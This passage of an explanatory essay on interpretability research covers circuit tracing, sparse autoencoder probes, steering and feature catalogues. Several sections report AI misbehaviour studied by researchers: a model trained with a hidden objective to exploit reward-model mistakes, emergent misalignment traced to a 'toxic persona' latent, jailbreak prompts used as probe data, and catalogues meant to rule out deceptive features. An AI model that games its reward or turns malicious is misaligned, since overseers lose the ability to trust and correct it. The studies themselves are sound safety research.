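The last factor depends on the sum, so later parts of the network can extract the answer from it. But the factor before it depends on the difference, and it is 0 when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. A network that uses this method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, should give less confident answers for such pairs, unless another wave provides the answer. A network that uses the method Nanda's team found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, should give equally confident answers for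 every pair.

Some networks matched one prediction and some matched the other. Modest changes to a network's design or training could switch it between the algorithms, and some networks ran several in parallel. Both algorithms use the circles, so the catalogue entry "number on a circle" would not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues could distinguish them because they knew the Clock algorithm well enough to work out what it ruled out. Their result also limits the claim that the arrangement persists, because the circles carry over across networks but the addition method may not.

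### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

Nobody can write down the whole algorithm of a commercial language model, so Anthropic's researchers tried to explain its behaviour one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which parts contributed to which others on the way to the model's next word. The steps are roughly these:

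1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the input to each block of neurons and uses a few latents to predict what that block and all later blocks will output.
2. Build a replacement model in which these latents stand in for the neurons. On the prompt under study, add back whatever the latents failed to predict, so that the outputs match the original exactly.
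3. Hold fixed the pattern of which tokens the model attends to. Each latent's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt, and the added errors.
4. Draw the latents as points and the contributions as arrows, drop the weak ones, and group similar latents by hand.
5. Change some of the latents in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph suggests.

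Suppose a latent that promotes the answer "Austin" has an input of 5, of which 3 comes from a latent for Texas, 1.5 from one for "say a capital" and 0.5 from an error. The graph shows three arrows with those weights. The arrow from the error means that 0.5 came from something in the model that the transcoder did not capture.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which could compute the same answer in a different way from the original model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for its best transcoder on the language model GPT-2 Small, about as good as Anthropic's results. Without the added errors, a model rebuilt from the transcoder's latents would often predict a different token from GPT-2 Small.

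In the rhyming experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained latents for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. The researchers had expected Claude to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. In that case, nothing about rabbits should have been active until that line was nearly finished.

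Those latents might have been unused, like BERT's phrase boundaries, so the researchers changed them directly. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the end of the first line, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The earlier words in the line changed too, so the latents affected the whole line, not just its last word. Across 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

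In this case, the hypothesis came first and turned out to be wrong, but the researchers still used it to choose the prompt and to work out when the latents should have been inactive. A catalogue of latents would not have revealed the planning. The entry for "rabbit" would presumably have shown passages about rabbits, but the surprise was that the latent was active where the text had not mentioned one.

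Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a fraction of what the model does, and a graph for a short prompt could take a few hours to understand. When they studied poems, they found latents for planned words in only about half. Either the transcoder lacked latents for the other words, or Claude doesn't always plan. Readers who see only the published examples may therefore overestimate what the method can do on a prompt of their own.

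Goodfire tried the method on a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small favours years after 1711. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire traced the prompt using 589,824 latents. The most influential latent for the answer "18" was most active just before later years in passages full of dates, so it looked like a "greater than" latent. But when Goodfire varied the starting year, the latent promoted much the same years each time, including 62 when the war began in year 90.

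Another of Goodfire's latents affected the answer only when the war began between years 6 and 14. Studying a single prompt can therefore turn up latents that explain the model's answer to that prompt but not its general behaviour. Goodfire did find interpretable latents that matter to the task, and counts the replication as partial support for the method. Goodfire also suggests that the transcoder may divide the computation differently from the model's own neurons.

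### The same experiment with ordinary neurons

Latents can vary with the random seed and leave reconstruction errors, so it would be simpler to trace circuits through the network's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that for some tasks these circuits are small enough to study, though most researchers had assumed they would be far too large.

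Arora and colleagues first tested this on grammar. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and removing them destroyed almost all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller. Earlier researchers had missed this partly because they measured the output of each block of neurons, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

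Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Anthropic's experiments, in which a model must name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced 257 neurons that contributed to the answer "Austin". They used an existing catalogue of labels to pick out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Anthropic had found in Claude, although Arora and colleagues studied a different model and used different units.

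To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each one by a chosen number. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" neurons did not alter the top answer, perhaps because other components compensated or because the label misdescribed their role.

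This is some of the best evidence that an arrangement can persist from one model to another, but it isn't an independent discovery. The researchers knew from Anthropic's work on another model which groups to expect, and they chose 23 of 257 neurons by their labels, which favoured finding those groups. The intervention results are stronger evidence because they could show that a group with a convincing label had no effect on the answer, as happened with one group.

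The experiment also shows both the usefulness and the limits of a catalogue. The labels let researchers sort the neurons much faster than they could have without them. But the label for one of the "say a capital" neurons, which mentioned the word "is" in text about state capitals, described only when the neuron fires. Across 50 questions about different cities, Arora and colleagues found that changing this one neuron could usually make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The neuron therefore helps the model get from a state to its capital, which nobody could have learned from the label alone.

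### Testing a circuit against chance

Researchers who find a circuit usually report that it reproduces most of the model's behavior on some task. A large enough random piece of the network might do the same, so *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three stricter tests.

The first test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. If it does, each should beat the other on about half of the examples, and Shi and colleagues allow anything between 40% and 60%. Another test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is still related to the whole model's performance. If it is, something outside the circuit must also be doing the task. The last test looks for connections the circuit doesn't need, by comparing the effect of removing each one with the effect of removing a connection the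 researchers had added at random.

They ran the tests on six published circuits. Two came from networks in which a person had written the algorithm into the weights, so the right answer was known. The other four were circuits that researchers had found in trained networks:

| Circuit | As good as the model | Nothing relevant left outside | No unneeded connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | pass | pass | pass |
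| Repeating an earlier sequence ("Durs" → "ley" after an earlier "Dursley") | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing a list of variables in computer code | fail | fail | pass |
| Naming the recipient ("John gave an apple to" → "Mary") | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The hand-written circuits are an important control, because they show that a correct circuit can pass. None of the discovered circuits passed all three tests. The two that failed completely came from GPT-2 Small, and the other two came from toy networks. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for later years, and about a fifth from the circuit for recipients, without making either circuit match the model less well.

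Despite these failures, there was still evidence that the circuits were real. The circuits for years and recipients matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For all four discovered circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. The researchers seem to have found roughly the right part of the model but misjudged which connections belonged to the circuit.

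Passing results also call for caution. A circuit passes the first two tests if they detect no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real one. They also say that results for these circuits change with the details of the experiment, such as what replaces the parts outside the circuit. But researchers can run all of these tests however the circuit was found. They need only a stated behaviour, a proposed circuit and a clear idea of what would count as evidence against it.

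### Several explanations that fit perfectly

Even a circuit that passes every test might not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for other such circuits in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

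Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies, which correspond closely to the two sides of the argument about hypotheses. The first, which cataloguers prefer, is to find the relevant part of the network and then work out what it does. The second is to propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry it out. When they used the second strategy, they tested each match by intervening on the neurons and checking whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm required.

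Neither strategy produced a unique answer. Many different subnetworks computed "exclusive or" perfectly, and a single subnetwork could have several valid interpretations. When the search started from a hypothesis instead, two algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place.

An invented neuron shows how one part can support two interpretations. Suppose its activation is simply the sum of the two inputs:

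| Inputs | Activation | "Above 0.5" | "Above 1.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

Someone who puts the cutoff at 0.5 will say the neuron detects whether at least one input is on, while someone who puts it at 1.5 will say it detects whether both are on. Each description is correct for all four combinations of inputs, and either feature can be combined with a suitable second one to compute "exclusive or".

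The same thing has happened with networks that people were seriously trying to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that analysed the same task and proposed explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but gave inconsistent mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues leave open how much this matters. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that makes this possible, but someone who wants to know what the network is doing will need stricter standards, or several kinds of evidence that agree.

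Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest standards for choosing between rival explanations. A good explanation should be simple, hard to adjust when new evidence contradicts it, and successful on data that nobody had when it was proposed. The Clock account did well on the last standard when it helped researchers see the circuit forming during training. That standard can't help with "exclusive or", because Méloux and colleagues had already used all four possible inputs. With a language model, there are always new prompts to test, but there are also far more candidate circuits to choose between.

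## When does unguided search find more than directed search?

An engineer who wants to control a language model may not care which of several valid circuits the model uses, as long as her method works. Suppose she wants to catch users who ask for help with a crime. She could train a probe on examples of such requests, which is a directed search because she decides what to look for. Or she could search a catalogue made without her problem in mind for latents that already detect them. Several groups have tried both approaches on tasks where they could check the answers.

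### 113 questions chosen in advance

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions include whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet is happy, and a harder one, whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and trained classifiers on the activations at the last token.

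Five standard methods, including an ordinary probe, used those activations directly. The alternative was to pass them through a Gemma Scope dictionary, which is a ready-made catalogue of features, keep the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between "yes" texts and "no" texts, and train a probe on those alone. Both approaches used the same labelled examples.

There was good reason to expect the latents to help when data were poor. A probe that can use thousands of raw numbers easily fits chance patterns in a small sample, and limiting it to a short list of meaningful latents leaves fewer of those patterns to fit.

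Comparing the best result from each side would favour the side with more methods, so the researchers imagined someone choosing from a toolkit. For each question, she tried every method on held-back texts, picked the best one, and scored it on fresh texts. When the toolkit included latents, she picked them for 14 of the 113 questions, and her average score was slightly lower than without them. A method can win on the held-back texts by luck and then do worse on the fresh ones.

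Latents did no better under conditions that should have suited them. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels. In some of these conditions the imaginary researcher picked latents for as many as 40 questions, but on average she gained nothing from having them.

Eight further tests changed the texts between training and scoring. One latent was labelled "mentions of living rooms". Given one English text with that phrase and one without, it ranked them correctly 99% of the time. When the researchers translated the texts into French, this fell to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The latent isn't active on the French phrase at all, and its label gives no indication of this.

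Anthropic's researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on one dataset. They had taken each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. So the team tried reading whole texts too:

| Comparison | Share of datasets on which latents won |
|---|---|
| Latents and ordinary probes both read the last token | 2.2% |
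| Latents read the whole text, ordinary probes only the last token | 19.6% |
| Both may read the whole text | 8.7% |

Most of the improvement in the middle row came from reading more of the text, which an ordinary probe can also do with a suitable design, so that row alone overstates how much more competitive latents became. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern: promising results for latents misled the researchers at first, and the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They add that they had really wanted the autoencoders to win.

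Even when probes that use latents score well, the result is hard to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained dictionaries with versions that keep part of the dictionary frozen at random values. Probes that used five latents from the frozen versions scored only 3% to 8% worse. Much of a probe's success therefore seems to come from the information in the activations and the labelled examples, and little from what the dictionary learned.

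Poor probing scores don't show that a network has no features to find, either. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built large artificial datasets from known features, some of which overlapped or tended to occur together. Latents trained on this data also made poor probes, even though the features were present by construction. Poor scores on a real model could therefore mean either that the dictionary missed the features or that the model doesn't have them.

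### Detecting harmful requests

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users with harmful intentions, a problem close to the engineer's. They predicted that latents would be most useful on unfamiliar prompts. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should learn what makes a request harmful and ignore the quirks of the training examples.

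They trained the probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts used *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on other collections, which included jailbreaks left out of training and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

An ordinary probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents from the public dictionary couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together fit those examples and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. This was the opposite of the prediction. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

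This is partly because the dictionary discards information. Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. Its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The lost information therefore mattered more on unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had hoped for an advantage.

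The team couldn't tell how much of the failure came from the dictionary. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it, or it may be one that their dictionary learned badly. Both explanations made sparse autoencoders less promising for practical use, and the team stopped prioritizing basic research on them. The team kept using them as a tool but speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

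However, the ordinary probe scored 0.999 after the researchers had used latents to help clean its training data. Early in the project, they inspected the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and found that one of the best responded to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions. They removed such differences before running the final comparison.

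### Steering and a partial rebuttal

*Steering* means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of doing this. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it was fluent ($f$), whether it followed the user's instruction ($i$) and whether it included the concept ($c$). The overall score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/f + 1/i + 1/c}$$

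and it counts as 0 if any of the three is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of answers scored under this scheme. With a latent for alcohol turned up, a model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly. The answer received 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other two criteria, so its score was 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the question.

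In AxBench, asking the model to include a given concept scored 0.894 on average, while steering with latents scored 0.165. Prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But another method that changes activations also outperformed latents, scoring 0.239. This method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. It requires some labelled texts and almost no computation.

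AxBench also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The best simple method scored 0.942 and latents scored 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent for each concept, the score for latents rose to 0.917. So most of the gap came from pairing latents with the wrong concepts, largely because of the labels in the catalogue.

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels had also spoiled the steering. They replaced the labels that language models had written with tags that people had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users ask and answer questions. Their procedure for each forum was roughly this:

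1. Measure how often each latent is active in each post.
2. Score how well its activity matches each tag, so that a good latent for "baseball" is active in most baseball posts and few others.
3. Discard rare tags, and latents that have little direct effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and find the best steering strength for each pair.

On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench's reference result. LoRA is a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of extra weights. Prompting steered the model better than the latents did. The same procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

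Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal, which seems right. It shows that some latents influence a model as a good label would lead one to expect. However, AxBench started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that their latents matched best. An engineer who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't choose the concept this way. Jørgensen and Hansen also set the steering strength separately for each latent, while AxBench had used one setting for all of them. Even with their old labels, the selected latents steered better than random ones, so the new labels account for only part of the improvement.

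The judge may also have been too strict. In one example, a latent for Spain made the model write a Spanish comment in its code, and the judge gave it 0 for including the concept. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering commercial products with latents. They describe steering this way as "controlled damage", and think it is more useful for checking what a latent represents.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as answers

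In all these tests, the researchers named the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is why latents lost. Their group includes the three researchers behind the theory of atomic features, so they are sympathetic to sparse autoencoders, but they accept the negative results. They distinguish tasks where a concept is an input, such as "make the model talk about baseball", from tasks where it is the answer, such as "what makes people click on a headline?" They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is ordinary.

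They give two reasons for expecting latents to do worse than other methods when the concept is specified in advance. A classifier that reads latents can't have more information than one that reads the activations, because the latents are computed from those activations. And people can already steer models by prompting them. But neither an ordinary probe nor a prompt can produce a list of candidate concepts for someone who doesn't know what to ask about.

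Peng and colleagues also point out that an unreliable latent does less harm when a researcher uses it only to come up with a hypothesis. Suppose a collection contains 100 headlines about protests, and a latent for protests is active on 60 of them. As a detector, it misses 40% of the headlines it should find. But if its label suggests that protests attract clicks, the researcher can have someone mark all 100 headlines and compare their clicks with those of other headlines, without using the latent again. If the label was wrong, the comparison will probably show that.

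Looking at everything also costs less than one might think. To test 100,000 latents, she has to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 100,000, as geneticists do in their scans. A result then has to be about 5.03 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for a single test. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, which adds 0.84 to each figure, she needs more headlines by a factor of

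$$\frac{(5.03 + 0.84)^2}{(1.96 + 0.84)^2} \approx 4.4$$

So she can test 100,000 ideas with 4.4 times the data she would need for one. If her first guess is usually right, the extra data are wasted. But if she would never have thought of the right concept, she couldn't have found it by testing her own guesses, however much data she had. The wide search could find it, unless the dictionary has no entry for it.

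### Headlines, speeches and preferences

The best evidence for the argument comes from a method that Rajiv Movva, one of the position paper's two lead authors, and colleagues published in 2025. They take a set of texts and an outcome, such as news headlines and how many readers engaged with each one. They run the texts through an embedding model, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the resulting vectors into latents. They select the latents that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement.

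Peng and colleagues compared the autoencoder's latents with alternatives that included asking a language model for hypotheses, grouping the texts by topic, counting short phrases, and selecting numbers from the embeddings without an autoencoder. They report that the latents produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and that people rated those hypotheses as more helpful. This is a stronger result than a list of interesting discoveries, because the other methods could have produced the same discoveries.

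This result is about headlines and readers, though, and the embedding model was only a tool for studying them. The latents could describe text very well without showing how the embedding model works. A hypothesis can also predict clicks without explaining them. For example, headlines about protests may get more clicks because they appear in weeks when people read more news, and someone would have to run an experiment to find out.

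Other researchers have used the same approach to study models, with the models' outputs as the texts. Some looked for latents that distinguish the answers of two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, and found that the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Movva and colleagues also searched the data used to train chatbots for features that predict which of two answers people prefer. In some of that data, people tended to prefer toxic answers and to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer might not have thought to check for either preference.

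All of these searches were partly guided. As in a genome scan, the researchers chose an outcome and searched for whatever predicted it, which gave them a way to reject most of the candidates.

### Finding a hidden objective

Discovery is hard to test fairly because the researcher who designs the test knows the answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic got around this by training a language model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams of researchers, who weren't told the objective, to investigate the model.

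The objective was to get high scores from the reward models that grade a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just the specific exploits it was trained on.

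Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using a combination of latents, unusual prompts and searches through that data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

This is less of a success for latents than it looks, because a simpler method, *semantic search*, was a strong rival. It finds documents that are close in meaning to a query, even if they use different words, and it worked well on the training data without a dictionary of latents. We also can't use the game to separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the only team without the weights also lacked the data.

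Semantic search had an advantage that it might not have elsewhere. Marks and colleagues had trained the objective into the model using documents that described it, so a search could find those documents. If a model picked up an objective by accident, perhaps no document would mention it. Outside researchers often have a model's weights but not its training data, and then they can't run the search. Latents should be more useful in both situations, but Marks and colleagues didn't test either one in this game.

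*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper also from 2025, studies a problem that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, had surprised people, so there was no obvious concept to train a probe on.

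The OpenAI team compared each latent's activation before and after the fine-tuning, and looked at the latents whose activation had increased most. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona" latent, was most active on passages that quote morally dubious characters. The original model began to give malicious answers when they turned this latent up, and a misaligned model's answers improved when they turned it down.

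The steering is important because fine-tuning changes many activations, and most of the changes may have nothing to do with malice. A researcher could also subtract the average activation before fine-tuning from the average afterwards, as in AxBench's simple method, and this might steer the model just as well without training a dictionary. But it would give her only a direction, with no passages to suggest that the model had taken on the manner of a villain. The latent was in the dictionary before anyone asked about fine-tuning, and it gave the researchers an idea to test.

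### Are unknown concepts a safe territory for latents?

Peng and colleagues' distinction fits most of this evidence. Latents do worse, or at best nearly as well, when someone has already named the concept and can collect examples of it, and their clearest successes come when nobody has named it. But some discovery results are less favourable to latents than the distinction suggests.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to search their datasets for mistakes they didn't already know about. One dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical text often conflicted with the official labels, and on inspection the latent was often right. Three language models also labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the official one on 25% of them.

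Another dataset is used to test whether a classifier can tell human passages from ChatGPT ones. One of the best latents for this task was active mainly on full stops, which have no obvious connection to authorship. The ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones were more likely to end in a space, so a classifier could do well by reading the last character.

In both cases, the researchers later made the same discovery with an ordinary probe. For CoLA, they looked at the sentences where the probe disagreed with the labels. For the ChatGPT dataset, they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that punctuation activated it most. Latents kept one advantage on CoLA. When the vote contradicted the official labels, the single latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than the ordinary probe did.

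The latents still contributed something, because the researchers used them to find both problems first, and it is easier to think of a second method once you know what it should find. Smith and colleagues say that with only ordinary probes, they might never have noticed their question marks without reading through the data by hand. But researchers can also run a probe on general text without knowing what will turn up, and if they did this routinely, latents would have less of an advantage.

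An ordinary probe also combines the differences it finds into a single score, while a dictionary's latents may list them separately. Suppose that ChatGPT's passages differed from human ones in their last character, their length and how often they used lists. The probe's top examples might show only the strongest of these differences. Kantamneni and colleagues mention the separation as a theoretical advantage of latents, and add that sites like Neuronpedia make latents quicker to look up.

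The line between known and unknown concepts is also less sharp than it looks. Peng and colleagues count the experiment on rhyme planning in Claude as a discovery of unknown concepts, although it began as a test of a specific expectation. Like the search for what makes people click, it started with a set question but left the answer open.

### Starting from a task

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their whole argument and still think latents deserve less attention. If the most important problems involve known concepts, such as detecting harmful requests, then a tool for finding unknown concepts has limited value. Its value depends on how many serious problems will be unanticipated.

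It is reasonable to expect many such problems. A developer can train a probe for deception only after deciding what deception looks like and collecting examples. Emergent misalignment shows that models can go wrong in ways their developers didn't foresee. Smith and colleagues say this is one reason people expect unsupervised tools to help with safety. They add that in their project, the latents were as useful for investigating datasets as for investigating models.

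Sceptics can reply that researchers can also come across surprises by reading a model's answers, searching its training data or asking another model to look for oddities. People discovered emergent misalignment itself by noticing strange answers, and latents helped to explain it afterwards. Whenever a simple method matches latents on a task, some researchers also conclude that interpretability of any kind will be needed less often than they had assumed.

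In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind generalised their response to these results in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They no longer aim for a complete map of the network, and propose that researchers instead start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a task that can measure progress on it. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and using more elaborate ones only if those fail.

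The test on harmful requests was an early example of this approach. Smith and colleagues chose a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, so that latents would get no credit merely for looking interpretable. They reasoned that latents should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to help with ambitious problems. They also doubted whether a model has a single true set of concepts to catalogue.

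Starting from a task makes failure easy to see, which fits Popper's view that scientific claims should be falsifiable. The team made a specific prediction about unfamiliar prompts and changed its plans when the prediction proved wrong. It is harder to set a task for finding problems that nobody has thought of. Nanda and colleagues therefore leave room for exploration, but they want people to limit the time they spend on it and to explore settings that are likely to matter. The auditing game offers another approach, in which one group plants a problem for another to find, though the first group still has to think of the problem.

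## Would a complete catalogue be enough?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs some assurance that it has no dangerous features besides those she has already found. Testing its behaviour can't give her much assurance, because there are far too many possible prompts to test and the model might misbehave on only a few. But the model has a fixed number of neurons, so in principle somebody could check every one.

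The main attraction of a complete catalogue is that it can show that a model has no feature for deceiving its users. A partial catalogue can show only that such a feature exists. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate among researchers from when GPT-4 was the leading model, uses the name *enumerative safety* for the plan of listing every feature to rule out a deceptive one. One participant was fairly pessimistic about the plan, because the list would probably have to meet something like a 99.9% standard.

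Suppose a model has ten dangerous features, each as likely to be missed as any other feature. A catalogue that is 99% complete has about a 90% chance of including all ten (0.99¹⁰), and one that is 99.9% complete has about a 99% chance. Dangerous features may well be rarer than most in ordinary text, which would make them easier to miss and lower these chances.

### Does each explained neuron help with the next?

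Cammarata suspects that mapping a whole network may be easier than mapping one corner of it, although one would expect it to take far more work. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each answer limits what the remaining ones can be. He adds that bigger models help in one way, because they learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

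The car circuit illustrates his point. Suppose nobody has labelled the car neuron, but a researcher already knows its weights and that its inputs detect wheels and windows. She can work out that the neuron needs both without looking at any photographs. If she also knows that a later neuron uses it to detect traffic jams, few candidates remain for what the neuron detects.

Cammarata applies this to deception. The category a researcher chooses for a probe may not match any single thing in the model. A chatbot might say something false because it is playing a character, going along with a user's mistake, or hiding something, and one probe could easily mix these up. Cammarata thinks "deception" is a useful place to start, but that the parts behind it probably have finer structure that matters for safety. He would rather map the whole network first and then look up the area of interest.

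Some evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, choosing them by their labels, top passages and effects on the output. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but, like latents, usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more helpful for finding problems the auditor didn't know about. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison would not be as simple between two dictionaries trained with different seeds.

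That comparison needs a full list of neurons, but it doesn't test whether understanding compounds. The crossword analogy is also imperfect, because a crossword has one solution, whereas Méloux and colleagues found small networks with several explanations that fitted perfectly. A wrong answer in a crossword also leads to wrong answers around it, much as the cat-and-car label and the theory of superposition supported each other.

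Cammarata says the improved InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, but that is one expert's impression of a small network. A better test would be to have AI agents label neurons in a random order, with access to all the earlier labels, and see whether the later labels take fewer experiments or predict activations better. As a control, some agents could get the same earlier labels attached to the wrong neurons. If those agents did just as well, then knowing what the other neurons do didn't help.

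### What the catalogues leave out

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues checked their largest dictionary for London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them, but the dictionary had entries for only about 60%. The researchers found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents.

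The dictionaries also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some of that may be noise that the model does not use, and some may be features too rare to be included. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by Dean Ball, quotes Chris Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Variance is a poor guide to how much this matters, because a small part of the activation can have a large effect on the output. Researchers can instead replace part of a model with their explanation of it and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the result as a share of the model's improvement over a crude baseline, such as guessing each word from the one before it. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* estimated, with a warning that the numbers needed checking, that an explanation of GPT-4 that scored below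 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5. With invented average errors of 6 for the baseline, 2.08 for GPT-3.5 and 2 for GPT-4, the sum is

$$\frac{6 - 2.08}{6 - 2} = 98\%$$

So an explanation could score 98% and still leave out everything that makes GPT-4 the better model. Another participant replied that the important differences probably lie in a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than in small improvements everywhere. That seems likely, but it doesn't help the developer much, because she can't tell from an average score whether her catalogue covers those places.

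Cataloguing neurons avoids the problem of missing entries, because the network's architecture specifies every neuron. But such a catalogue doesn't cover attention heads, and its description of a neuron can still be incomplete. One participant pointed out that a network may have many neurons that activate on French text and that they can't all be doing the same thing, so the label "French" may leave out much of what each one contributes.

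The newest figures are better, but the descriptions are still incomplete. In Tigges and colleagues' simulation test, guesses based on a neuron's description undid 73% of the restorable damage, so the description missed about a quarter of what the neuron's strong activations did.

Their finding that weak activations matter little on average would leave much less to explain, but it came from one model, and only from the blocks that the model switches on selectively. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models. It counted how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%, the figure Goodfire had measured. The table shows the families of ordinary models, which run all their neurons on every token.

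| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
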